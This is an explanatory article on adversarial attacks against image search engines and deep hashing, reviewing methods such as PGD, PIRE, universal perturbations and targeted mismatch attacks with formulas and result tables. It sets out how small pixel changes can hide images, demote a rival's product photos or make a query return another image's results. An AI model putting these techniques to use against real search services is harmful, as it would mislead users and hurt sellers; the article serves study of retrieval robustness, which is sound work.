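# Adversarial attacks on image retrieval and deep hashing, and what they teach about image-text search

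## How does image search work, and what can an attacker change?

Content-based image retrieval means searching a collection of pictures with a picture instead of words. The user submits a query image, and the engine returns pictures from its collection, called database images, in order of how closely they resemble it. People use these engines to find where to buy a lamp they have photographed, or to work out where a photo was taken. *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) described an engine that indexed tens of billions of images and responded in under 200 milliseconds. *Learning a Unified Embedding for Visual Search at Pinterest* (Zhai, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported more than 600 million visual searches a month on Pinterest.

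Image search engines use neural networks to compare pictures, and a change to a picture that a person would hardly notice can completely alter a network's output. Adversarial attacks exploit this weakness. They can make a search with a photograph of a dog return cars, or rank one seller's product above a competitor's. How an attack works depends on how the engine processes a picture between the upload and the list of results.

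### From picture to ranked list

An image search engine first resizes each picture. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) describes a typical system, which rescales the picture so that its longer side has a fixed length. Pinterest's evaluation set-up instead shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and kept the central 224 by 224. Resizing matters to an attacker because adversarial changes tend to consist of fine detail, which shrinking blends away. Tolias and colleagues observed that even two implementations of the same shrinking method could lead to different results in later steps.

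The resized picture then goes through a convolutional neural network, which outputs a W × H × D grid of numbers. Each of the D layers is a feature map, which records how strongly one learned visual pattern appears at each of W × H positions in the picture. Pooling reduces each feature map to a single number, so the grid becomes a list of D numbers. D is 256, 512 or 2048 for many popular networks. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each map, and average pooling takes the mean. Radenović, Tolias and Chum (2017), in *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*, proposed a formula that covers both. It raises each value to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Pooling of this kind discards the position of each pattern, so two pictures that look quite different can in principle end up with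 the same D numbers.

Finally, the engine scales the list to length 1. Many systems also apply whitening, which stops patterns that usually occur together from counting twice, and then rescale the list again. The result is the picture's descriptor. Because all descriptors have length 1, the engine can measure the similarity of two pictures by the inner product of their descriptors, which it computes by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Identical descriptors score 1, and lower scores mean less similar pictures.

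An engine computes the descriptors of its database images in advance. When a query arrives, the engine runs only the query through the network to get its descriptor, then finds the closest stored descriptors, which is called nearest-neighbour search. The simplest method compares the query with every stored descriptor. According to *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used open-source search toolkit, fast implementations stop doing this at around 10,000 vectors and search only the parts of the collection most likely to hold the answer.

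Bing's engine worked in three stages. First, a crude matching step cut billions of candidates to several million within a few milliseconds. The second stage compared one compressed descriptor per image and cut those to thousands. A ranking model then weighed the full set of features, which included several networks' descriptors, dominant colour, detected objects and text from the web page. An attacker who wants a particular picture in the final list has to get it through all three stages, while most academic experiments attack a single descriptor and a single distance.

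### Hash codes and other short descriptions

A descriptor of 2048 numbers takes up 8 kilobytes. For ten billion images that comes to about 80 terabytes, and the engine needs fast access to all of it. Hashing addresses the problem by replacing the descriptor with a hash code, a short string of +1 and −1 values. In deep hashing a neural network f learns to produce the code. As Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, write it,

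h = sign(f(x)),

where x is the picture, f(x) is a list of K real numbers, and sign turns every positive number into +1 and every negative one into −1. If K is 4 and the network outputs (0.7, −1.2, 0.1, −0.4), the code is (+1, −1, +1, −1). The third output lies close to zero, and a small change to the picture could flip it.

The engine compares two codes by their Hamming distance d, the number of positions in which they differ. Training pushes pictures with the same label towards codes a small distance apart and pictures with different labels towards codes far apart. For values of +1 and −1 there is a convenient identity:

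d = (K − h·h′)/2.

In the inner product h·h′, each position where the codes agree contributes +1 and each position where they differ contributes −1. With d differences, the total is (K − d) − d, or K − 2d, and solving for d gives the formula. For the code above and (+1, −1, −1, −1), the inner product is 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the distance is (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

The identity lets researchers treat a count of differing bits as an inner product, which suits the gradient methods that train networks. *A Survey on Deep Hashing Methods* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why the sign function is still an obstacle. A function's gradient gives the direction in which to adjust its inputs, but the sign function's gradient is zero everywhere except at zero itself, so it gives no direction. Almost all methods therefore train with a smooth approximation such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1,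 and switch to the sign function when the system goes into use. Attackers face the same problem and also use a smooth approximation.

A 64-bit code occupies 8 bytes, roughly a thousandth of the space of the 2048-number descriptor, so the codes for ten billion images fit into about 80 gigabytes. Comparison is also fast, since a processor can mark the differing bits of two codes with one instruction and count them with another. *Polysemous codes* (Douze, Jégou and Perronnin, 2016) reports 1.19 billion such comparisons per second on a single processor core. However, the codes rank images more coarsely, because the distance between two 64-bit codes can take only 65 values (0 to 64). Searches of a large collection therefore produce many ties, and engines often re-rank the best candidates with the original descriptors.

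Product quantization is the main alternative to binary codes. It cuts a descriptor into short pieces and replaces each piece with the position of the most similar entry in a learned list of typical pieces. The engine can then estimate the distance between two pictures by adding up precomputed distances between list entries.

Bing first reduced the descriptor's dimensions and then used this method, going from 8 kilobytes to 25 bytes per image. The method estimates distances more accurately than binary codes of the same size but is slower, making 222 million comparisons per second with 8-byte codes in the 2016 measurements. Pinterest chose binary codes, which it made by thresholding its descriptors at zero. In its product search test, thresholding at first lowered the share of correct top results from 47.5% to 41.9%, but after changes to the network the binary version reached 52.8%. Binary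 codes were therefore good enough for a large commercial service, which is one reason to take attacks on them seriously.

### How to compute a small harmful change

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to an image's pixel values, chosen to alter a network's output. Most of the research limits its size with a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. Bai and colleagues used a budget of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The budget is only a rough guide to whether a person would notice the perturbation, since the same ε is more visible on a clear sky than on gravel.

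The standard way to find a good perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ).

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Its gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇L, shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to within that limit. In practice, the attacker also keeps every value within the range of a valid image. Repeating this process tens or thousands of times produces the perturbation. To minimise a quantity, such as the distance to a chosen descriptor,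 the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of small images (handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs), so it doesn't prove that the same holds for search engines, but PGD became the usual tool in retrieval too.

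Adapting a classifier attack to image search requires changing only the loss, but that change is not simple. A classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, so an attack succeeds as soon as the label changes. A search engine returns a list of images instead. If the collection holds 500 photographs of the same tower, a perturbation that moves the query away from the nearest 20 leaves 480 others to take their place. The attack has to change the query's whole neighbourhood before the user notices anything wrong.

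Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) stress in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* that a picture's rank depends on the query and on every other picture in the collection. An unaltered database image can drop ten places because somebody uploaded ten closer matches. Rank is also a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues therefore express the desired order as inequalities. To promote picture c for query q, they compare it with every other picture x and add a penalty of max(0, d(q,c) − d(q,x)), where d is the distance between descriptors. The penalty is zero once c is the closer of the two, and PGD can reduce the sum of these penalties.

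### The attacker's choices

An attacker may alter the query image or a database image, depending on which they can access. Zhou and colleagues give commercial examples of both. A seller who uploads product photos can perturb them to raise their ranking or, if able, perturb a rival's photos to lower theirs. Someone who intercepts searches on their way to the engine can perturb the queries. Database images are harder to attack because the perturbation has to work for queries that other people submit later, whereas a perturbed query has to work for only one search.

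Some attackers mean no harm. A photographer might perturb her pictures before publishing them so that search engines cannot match them. Tolias and colleagues imagine a user who wants to find out whether a sensitive photo of his is circulating online without giving it to the search engine, so he submits a disguised query instead.

Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack only has to make the results wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the outcome, such as pictures of a certain category, the results for another image, or a higher rank for a particular product. Targeted attacks are more demanding because the attacker must move the descriptor or code to a specific place, not just away from its original one.

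Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's parameters and can calculate the gradients that PGD needs. A black-box attacker, who doesn't know the parameters, can compute the perturbation on a network of his own, called a surrogate model, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the unknown network. He can also submit many slightly different images and learn from the results. Much of the interesting work assumes partial knowledge. Tolias and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows the network but may not know the pooling method or the size to which the engine shrinks its images. The black-box case is the realistic one for a commercial engine, so a success rate from a white-box experiment is better read as a measure of how fragile a network is than as a forecast of what an outsider could do to a running service.

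### Measuring the damage

Suppose a collection holds two images of dogs, two of cats and one of a car, and a user submits a photograph of a dog. An attacker perturbs the photograph so that the search returns cats.

| Query | Results in order | Average precision, dogs correct | Average precision, cats correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dog, cat, dog, car, cat | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Perturbed | cat, cat, car, dog, dog | 0.33 | 1.00 |

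Average precision is the average, over the correct pictures in the list, of the share of results that are correct up to and including that picture. In the first row, the dogs are in places 1 and 3, where the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over many queries. It is higher when correct pictures appear early, and an untargeted attack tries to lower it. The last column shows average precision when the attacker's chosen label counts as the correct one. Its mean over many queries is the t-MAP, which Bai and colleagues introduced for targeted attacks. A targeted attack tries to raise it.

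A t-MAP score needs to be compared with its value before the attack, which can differ widely between datasets. For unaltered queries with 32-bit codes, Bai and colleagues found a t-MAP of 1.36% on a set drawn from ImageNet and 36.03% on NUS-WIDE, another photo collection. Random noise within the attack's budget barely changed either number (to 1.24% and 36.15%), which also shows that a perturbation of a given size has little effect unless it points in the right direction.

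Recall@K is a cruder measure. It is the share of queries with at least one correct picture among the first K results (K here counts results, not bits). In the example, the attack lowers Recall@1 from 1 to 0, but Recall@4 stays at 1 because a dog still appears in fourth place. Papers on search indexes instead use "recall" to mean the share of the true nearest neighbours that a fast approximate search finds. An attack can leave this figure unchanged, because the index still finds the true nearest neighbours of a descriptor that the attack has moved to the wrong place.

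### Images and text in one space

Image-text search can use a joint embedding, in which an image and a text with the same meaning have vectors that lie close together in one space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), with a training set of 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and their outputs have the same number of dimensions. *CLIP with Quality Captions* (2024) describes how training compares every image in a batch with every text, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of the other combinations. A photograph of a cat then lies near the words "a photo of a cat", so the nearest-neighbour search used to match images with each other can also find images for a written query or text for an image.

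## How does a small perturbation make a search return irrelevant images?

The first attempts to hide images from search engines came before neural descriptors. Around 2010, many engines relied on SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a hand-designed method that finds keypoints (distinctive points such as corners) in a picture and records the pattern of light and dark around each one. These engines returned pictures that shared many keypoints with the query, so an attacker could try to hide a picture by altering the pixels around its keypoints until the detector missed them.

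*Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (Do, Kijak and colleagues, 2010) tested another team's attacks of this kind on a real search system with a large collection, and they failed to break it. But in *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*, from the same year, the same researchers concealed images by removing keypoints and forging new ones at the same time.

Both papers were about finding copies of a picture. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2019) later tested five keypoint attacks on a search for other photographs of the same building. The search used Oxford5k, a standard collection of about 5,000 photographs with 55 queries showing 11 Oxford buildings. Without an attack, the SIFT engine had an mAP of 51.6%. One method that only removed keypoints raised it to 53.0%. The most effective attack, which smoothed parts of the picture and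 forged keypoints, lowered it to 42.2%.

A SIFT engine adds up evidence from many separate points, so an attacker has to spoil a large share of them. A neural descriptor summarises the whole picture, so small changes to every pixel can add up to move the descriptor in one direction.

### Pushing the descriptor away

Liu and colleagues named their attack on neural descriptors PIRE (Perturbations for Image Retrieval Error). It needs the network and the query image, but no labels and no other pictures. If f(x) is the descriptor of picture x and v is the perturbation, the attacker tries to

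maximise ‖f(x) − f(x + v)‖², with no entry of v larger than ε.

This is the squared distance between the old descriptor and the new one. Because descriptors have length 1, it equals 2 − 2 f(x)·f(x + v). Making the distance as large as possible is therefore the same as minimising the loss

L(v) = f(x)·f(x + v),

which is the similarity between the perturbed picture and the original. The calculation cannot start from the unaltered picture, because there the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, and so the gradient is zero too. PIRE starts from a random v and then follows the gradient for a few hundred steps.

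It may seem surprising that an attacker can ruin a search without knowing what the collection contains. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, explain it with the triangle inequality. Let D be the distance between descriptors, x′ the perturbed query and y a correct match. Then

D(x′, y) ≥ D(x′, x) − D(x, y).

Suppose a match lies 0.3 from the original query and the attack moves the query by 1.2. The match is now at least 0.9 away, and so is every other picture that was within 0.3. A single large move therefore takes the query away from all 500 photographs of the one tower. Bouniot and colleagues point out that the attack can still fail if the query lands in an empty region, where the correct matches are far away but still closer than anything else. The attacker then has to move the query further.

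Liu and colleagues tested PIRE on a search engine that used ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, and GeM, the power-based pooling of Radenović and colleagues. On Oxford5k, PIRE lowered the mAP from 74.4% to 18.0% after 200 steps and to 2.3% after 500. On a similar collection of Paris landmarks, the mAP fell from 87.3% to 7.2%. Random noise that degraded the Oxford pictures about as much lowered the mAP only to 71.5%, so poor image quality does not explain the drop. Perturbations computed on VGG, an older network, lowered the ResNet engine's mAP to 2.9%, although they damaged the pictures more visibly.

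These perturbations were not especially small. An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so saving the picture rounds away very slight changes. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues at first multiplied the finished perturbation by ten, and later enlarged it just enough to survive rounding. They measured the damage with structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures and falls as the picture degrades. The perturbed Oxford queries scored 0.75 after 200 steps and 0.69 after 500, compared with about 0.94 for the better keypoint attacks. Bouniot and colleagues object that people may notice the noise because the method sets no limit on its size. The formula does contain a limit, but Liu and colleagues enlarge the perturbation after applying it.

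Bouniot and colleagues found that a small perturbation can be enough. They attacked a system that looks for the same pedestrian in pictures from several cameras, changing each pixel value by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their version of the push, the Self Metric Attack, took 15 PGD steps from a slightly noisy copy of the picture. It lowered the mAP from 76.0% to 2.3% on Market-1501, a standard collection for this task.

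### Which direction to push

The attack in *Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng and colleagues, 2018) pushes the perturbed image's descriptor, f(x′), toward −f(x), the exact opposite of the original descriptor. For descriptors of length 1, the squared distance to that point is 2 + 2 f(x)·f(x′), so the goal is again to minimise similarity to the original. On Market-1501 and a collection of bird photographs, the attack lowered Recall@K and mAP more than attacks designed for classifiers did. It had no clear advantage against an ordinary classifier. *U-Turn* (2023), the journal version, extended the comparison to five retrieval datasets and found the same result. Its explanation is that classifier attacks change the predicted probabilities and affect the descriptor only indirectly.

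Bouniot and colleagues found that aiming for the opposite point worked much less well than a simple push. With the same budget and computing time as the push, it lowered the mAP on Market-1501 only from 76.0% to 43.7%. When the engine compared descriptors by direction alone, it lowered the mAP only from 77.5% to 75.7%, while the simple push still reduced it to 0.3%.

A possible reason is that the straight path from f(x) to −f(x) passes through zero, so an attack that starts from the unaltered image may spend its steps shortening the descriptor instead of turning it. That would disrupt a search engine that measures Euclidean distance but hardly affect one that ignores the descriptor's length, which matches the results. Two losses with the same ideal end point can therefore have very different effects after 15 steps.

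An attacker who has other pictures can do slightly better. Bouniot and colleagues' strongest attack pushed the query away from pictures of the same person and pulled it towards the person whose pictures were furthest away, which reduced the mAP to 0.5%. Pulling alone was less effective than pushing alone at perturbation budgets below 5, and pulling towards a randomly chosen person was always less effective than pushing.

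### One perturbation for every image

PIRE needs hundreds of gradient steps for each new picture. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a generative network to attack retrieval, using a small number of unlabelled pictures. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) computes a single perturbation δ that an attacker can add to any picture.

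One of Liu and colleagues' smaller tests hints that this might be possible. Perturbing a query photograph of Christ Church in Oxford lowered its average precision from 93.9% to 2.8%. When the researchers also perturbed every correct match in the database, average precision rose to 34.5%, which suggests that the query and its matches had moved in partly the same direction. A query of the Arc de Triomphe gave a similar result. But pictures of the same building might well move alike anyway, so the test provides little evidence about unrelated pictures.

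*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual explanation for classifiers. The shortest way to change a picture's label is to move the picture straight across the nearest boundary between two classes. The boundaries near different pictures have related orientations, so a small set of directions crosses many of them. Search engines have no class boundaries, so the explanation applies to them only by analogy.

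Li and colleagues needed something to take the place of labels. They computed the descriptors of 6,403 photographs of landmarks and sorted them into clusters with K-means, a standard method that groups nearby points. A photograph's cluster number then served as its pseudo-label. With 1,691 further photographs, they built the perturbation by repeating these steps:

1. Resize a photograph to a random size and stretch δ to fit it.
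2. Add δ to the photograph and keep all pixel values within the valid range.
3. Compute the new descriptor and a loss that measures how well the original neighbourhood has survived.
4. Change δ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and cut back any entry larger than ε.
5. If too many entries have reached the limit, halve δ so that it can keep changing.

The network stays fixed. Because every photograph adjusts the same perturbation δ, changes that help with most photographs accumulate over many rounds, while changes that help with only one tend to cancel out.

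The main experiment compared three losses for step 3. The label-wise loss copies attacks on classifiers. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the cluster of each photograph. If Z_i is its score for cluster i and t is the photograph's original cluster, the loss is

max(0, Z_t − max Z_i), where the inner maximum covers every cluster except t.

It reaches zero as soon as any other cluster scores higher.

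The pair-wise loss uses distances between descriptors. For each perturbed photograph with descriptor f′, it takes a photograph k from the same cluster and a photograph j from the cluster furthest away:

max(0, α + d(f_j, f′) − d(f_k, f′)).

This is zero only when the unrelated photograph j is closer than the related photograph k by a margin α.

The list-wise loss covers a whole ranking. It samples photographs from all the clusters, puts them in order of distance from the query, and scores that order with discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

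DCG = Σ (2^y_i − 1) / log₂(i + 1),

where y_i is the relevance of the picture in place i. A picture of relevance 3 adds 7 points in first place, 3.5 in third and about 2 in tenth, so the top of the list counts most. Dividing by the score of the ideal order gives the normalised version, NDCG, which lies between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues take the reverse of the original order as the ideal, so that moving towards it brings unrelated pictures to the top.

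Positions in a list have no useful gradient, so the researchers approximate one. For each pair of images, they calculate how much NDCG would change if the two swapped places, then weight the gradient of the pair's distances from the query by that amount. The swaps that would damage the ranking most therefore have the most influence on δ.

### Why attacking the ranking beats flipping labels

Li and colleagues tested the perturbations on the Oxford and Paris collections and on ROxford and RParis, corrected versions of those collections with easy, medium and hard settings. For ResNet-101 with GeM pooling, mean average precision on medium ROxford fell from 63.1% to 45.6% with the label-wise loss, 24.3% with the pair-wise loss and 23.2% with the list-wise loss. About eight of the first ten results were correct before the attack, compared with about six after an attack using the label-wise loss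 and fewer than three after one using the list-wise loss.

The table gives the share of the original score that each attack removed, averaged over the four collections and two measures (mAP and the share of the first ten results that are correct). AlexNet is a small early network, and MAC is max pooling.

| Network and pooling | Label-wise | Pair-wise | List-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.5% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
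| AlexNet, GeM | 43.5% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.8% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.6% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-101, MAC | 31.3% | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-101, GeM | 23.8% | 66.7% | 68.5% |

The label-wise loss probably does worse because it stops too early. Once a photograph has crossed into a neighbouring cluster, the loss is zero and stops changing δ, even if most of the correct matches are still close by. The other two losses keep changing δ until unrelated pictures are closer than related ones, which is necessary for the user to get bad results. The same reasoning fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that classifier attacks are weak against retrieval.

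This explanation fits VGG-16 poorly, since flipping pseudo-labels there works almost as well as disturbing distances. Li and colleagues attribute the list-wise loss's advantage to the extra ranking information it uses, but the advantage is small. Going from pseudo-labels to pairs adds 5 to 43 percentage points, while going from pairs to whole lists adds only 1 to 4. On the original Paris collection, the pair-wise loss even damaged VGG-16 with GeM pooling slightly more than the list-wise loss did (an mAP of 30.9% against 32.3%). The evidence for attacking distances instead of labels is strong, but an attack that used only pairs would be only slightly less effective than one that used whole lists.

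All of these figures come from white-box tests, though Li and colleagues also tried the perturbation on other networks and on Google Images.

### What happens when the picture changes size

A perturbation that works at one image size may fail at another. Li and colleagues measured this by varying the image sizes they used to build the perturbation, δ. For AlexNet with GeM pooling, a perturbation built at 362 by 362 pixels lowered the original score by 16.9% on average. Building it at 1024 by 1024 increased the drop to 24.7%, and using random sizes between 256 and 1024 pixels increased it to 56.9%. A narrower range of 768 to 1024 pixels produced a drop of only 39.2%. For VGG-16, the drop similarly rose from 25.9% at the smallest fixed size to 63.7% with random sizes.

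A convolutional network responds to patterns a certain number of pixels wide. Stretching the perturbation δ changes the width of its patterns, so a pattern that strongly affects the network at an image size of 362 pixels may have little effect at 1024. Random resizing favours patterns that work at many sizes.

PIRE, by Liu and colleagues, has no such preparation, and shrinking the image makes it much less effective. The table shows mAP on Oxford5k with queries cropped to the building.

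| Query size | Original | After PIRE (500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.1% | 55.9% |
| 80% | 74.3% | 41.4% |
| 100% | 78.4% | 3.9% |
| 200% | 62.0% | 12.1% |

Shrinking the attacked image to half its size removes most of the attack's effect. Enlarging it helps much less. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because enlarging only adds pixels between the perturbed ones, whereas shrinking changes most of the perturbed pixels. Cropping also helped only partly. Queries cropped to 80% of their size had an mAP of 27.3% under attack and 76.0% without it.

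An attacker can prepare a perturbation for shrinking, so this does not make shrinking a good defence. The usual shrinking methods replace groups of pixels with weighted averages, so, apart from rounding, shrinking a perturbed picture gives the same result as shrinking the picture and the perturbation separately and adding them. Step 1 of Li and colleagues' method already prepares δ for shrinking, and an attacker could build the same step into an attack on a single image.

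### Do high-dimensional neighbourhoods explain the weakness?

Laurent Amsaleg, who worked on the 2010 SIFT papers, later proposed a more general explanation with his colleagues. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2017) argues that nearest-neighbour rankings become easier to disturb as local intrinsic dimensionality rises. This quantity describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If the number of images within distance r of a query grows in proportion to r^m, the local intrinsic dimensionality is m. For points scattered evenly over a flat sheet, m is 2, because doubling the radius takes in four times as many points. For image descriptors, m can be far smaller than the number of values in each descriptor.

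Under this growth rule, the k-th nearest picture is about k^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest one. With m = 2, the 100th picture is 10 times as far away as the first. With m = 20 it is only 1.26 times as far, and with m = 100 only 1.05 times. When the distances are that similar, moving the query slightly towards the 100th picture can make that picture the nearest.

This also fits the finding that random noise fails as an attack. In a space with many dimensions, a random move is almost at right angles to the direction of every neighbour, so it increases all the distances by similar amounts and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged.

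The argument explains less about the size of the effects in this section. It covers how far a descriptor has to move, but not why changing pixels by 5 steps out of 255 should move it so far, which depends on how strongly the network amplifies particular patterns of pixels. An mAP of 2.3% also means that nearly all the correct matches have dropped far down the ranking, which is a much larger disturbance than bringing one distant picture to the top. The correct matches may form a tight group with a wide gap around it, and the growth rule near the query doesn't predict the width of that gap.

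Intrinsic dimensionality also cannot explain why attacks on the same system differ in the damage they do. ResNet-101 with GeM pooling produces the same descriptors for unaltered photographs whichever loss the attacker uses, yet the list-wise loss reduced the score by 68.5% and the label-wise loss reduced it by 23.8%. The resizing experiment more than tripled the damage to AlexNet without changing the network or the collection.

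Comparing networks gives only weak evidence that higher intrinsic dimensionality makes a search easier to attack. With GeM pooling, the damage from the list-wise loss rises with descriptor length, from 56.9% for AlexNet (256 numbers) to 63.7% for VGG-16 (512) and 68.5% for ResNet-101 (2048). With max pooling, however, VGG-16 loses more than ResNet-101. Descriptor length is also a poor guide to intrinsic dimensionality, which neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured. A better test would keep the network and the attack fixed and check whether queries with high local intrinsic dimensionality lose their correct matches at smaller values of ε.

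## How can an image be made to return another image's results?

PIRE moves a query away from its correct matches but doesn't control which wrong pictures replace them. Tolias and colleagues introduced the targeted mismatch attack, which lets a user choose the results. The attack uses a target, the picture whose results the user wants, and a carrier, a picture the user is willing to show. It alters the carrier until its descriptor matches the target's. The engine then returns the target's results for a picture that looks nothing like the target. In their main example, a photograph of a flower retrieves pictures of a tower.

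In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took pairs of unrelated photographs and changed one to make a late layer of a classifier respond to it as it did to the other. They changed each pixel value by at most 10 of its 255 steps. In CaffeNet, an early classifier, this reduced the distance between the two photographs' representations to 12% of the original. Across six networks, the two photographs had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% to 91% of cases. A version of CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights was just as easy to fool, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from the design of such networks rather than their training.

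### Matching the target while keeping the carrier

Tolias and colleagues minimise a loss with two parts:

L(x) = m(x, x_t) + λ‖x − x_c‖².

Here x is the picture the attacker is changing, x_t is the target and x_c is the carrier. The match term m is small when the network responds to x as it does to the target. The second term is the distortion, which is the squared change to the carrier's pixel values, averaged over the whole picture. The weight λ determines how much distortion counts. There is no perturbation budget ε, so a single pixel may change a lot if that improves the match.

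The optimisation starts from the carrier and usually takes 100 steps with Adam, a standard gradient method that adapts its step size.

With λ = 0, the loss has a perfect solution at x = x_t, which would mean submitting the picture the user wants to hide. In the experiments, the optimisation instead found a good match much closer to the carrier. A photograph of 1024 by 768 pixels has about 2.4 million pixel values, while AlexNet's descriptor has 256 numbers, so a huge number of different pictures must have nearly the same descriptor as the target.

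The table shows the results on RParis as λ increased. The last column is the square root of the distortion on the 255-step scale, which gives a typical change per pixel value.

| λ | Mean similarity to the target | Distortion | Typical change (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.0177 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.0083 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.0026 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.0008 | 7 |

If two descriptors of length 1 have similarity s, the distance between them is √(2 − 2s). Replacing one with the other as the query changes any database image's score by at most that distance. At a similarity of 0.990 the limit is 0.14, so images that scored well ahead of the rest for the target stay ahead. At 0.767 the limit is 0.68, which allows almost any reordering.

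Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 halves the distortion and lowers similarity by only 0.003. But all the good matches involve changes much larger than the 5 or 8 steps common in untargeted attacks. That is acceptable for a disguised query, which only has to look unlike the target, but it would be a problem if the carrier had to pass as an untouched photograph. Sabour and colleagues got close matches with changes of at most 10 steps, but they matched one layer at one image size, while the pictures in the table had to match at several sizes.

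### What the attacker has to know

Tolias and colleagues propose three match terms for different degrees of knowledge. All three need the parameters of the engine's convolutional network. The simplest compares descriptors:

m = 1 − h(x)·h(x_t),

where h is the descriptor after pooling. To use it, the attacker must also know the pooling method and the size at which the engine processes pictures.

The second compares the whole W × H × D grid of activations that the network produces before pooling, which the paper calls the activation tensor:

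m = ‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖² / (W·H·D).

Two pictures with identical grids have identical descriptors under every pooling method, including methods that pool separate regions. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which method the engine uses.

However, the grid also records where in the picture each pattern appears. Matching it draws the target's shapes into the carrier, and the attacker needs a λ above zero to keep them from becoming visible. Even then, an engine's operator can expose the target through inversion, which means running the perturbed carrier through the network and looking for a picture that would produce the same activations. When Tolias and colleagues tried this, the target's content reappeared in the reconstruction, though not when the attack used either of the other match terms. The reconstruction was less faithful at image sizes that the attack had not used.

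The third match term keeps the activation values and ignores their positions. For each feature map i, it compares a histogram u_i of the values in the map:

m = (1/D) Σ ‖u_i(x) − u_i(x_t)‖.

Suppose one of the target's feature maps has four positions, with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its maximum is 0.9, its average is 0.3, and GeM pooling with p = 3 gives about 0.57. A carrier with 0.57 in all four positions has the same GeM value but a different maximum and average. A carrier with the target's four values in a different order matches all three. The histogram loss is zero only when the carrier has the same values as the target, in any order. An ordinary histogram changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, so the loss counts each value partly towards several neighbouring bins.

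The next table shows the mAP of the original target queries on RParis and how many points it fell when a perturbed carrier replaced them. The network was AlexNet, and the engine processed images at the size the attacker had prepared them for. The attack in the "several poolings" column averaged the descriptor loss over a set of likely pooling methods.

| Engine's pooling | Original mAP | GeM only | Several poolings | Histogram | Tensor |
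|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeM | 41.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Max | 37.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 32.9 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Regional max | 44.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum | 38.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

An attacker who prepares only for GeM loses 4.4 points if the engine uses average pooling, where the similarity to the target drops to 0.909. With the histogram loss, the attacker loses 0.1 points. Averaging over several pooling methods works about as well as the histogram, so an attacker who can list the likely methods is only slightly hindered by not knowing which one the engine uses. The tensor loss leaks information and has no clear advantage to make up for it. It is also slow. A version that covered several image sizes took 68.4 seconds per picture, while the plain descriptor loss took 1.9 seconds at a single size.

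Nearly all the experiments behind these averages used the same flower photograph as the carrier, so they provide little evidence about how much the choice of carrier matters.

### When the engine resizes the picture

Shrinking a query removes much of PIRE's effect. A targeted attack is more vulnerable to shrinking because its query must also still match the target afterward. Tolias and colleagues therefore compute the match term on shrunken copies of the carrier and the target, but measure the distortion at full size. If they don't know what image size the search engine uses, they average the match term over a range of sizes.

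Preparing for a set of image sizes is not enough when the engine uses a size outside that set. With ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network), GeM pooling and the histogram loss, the perturbed carriers lost only 1.9 points on RParis at full size, but 20.7 of 49.7 points at 512 pixels, which was not in the set.

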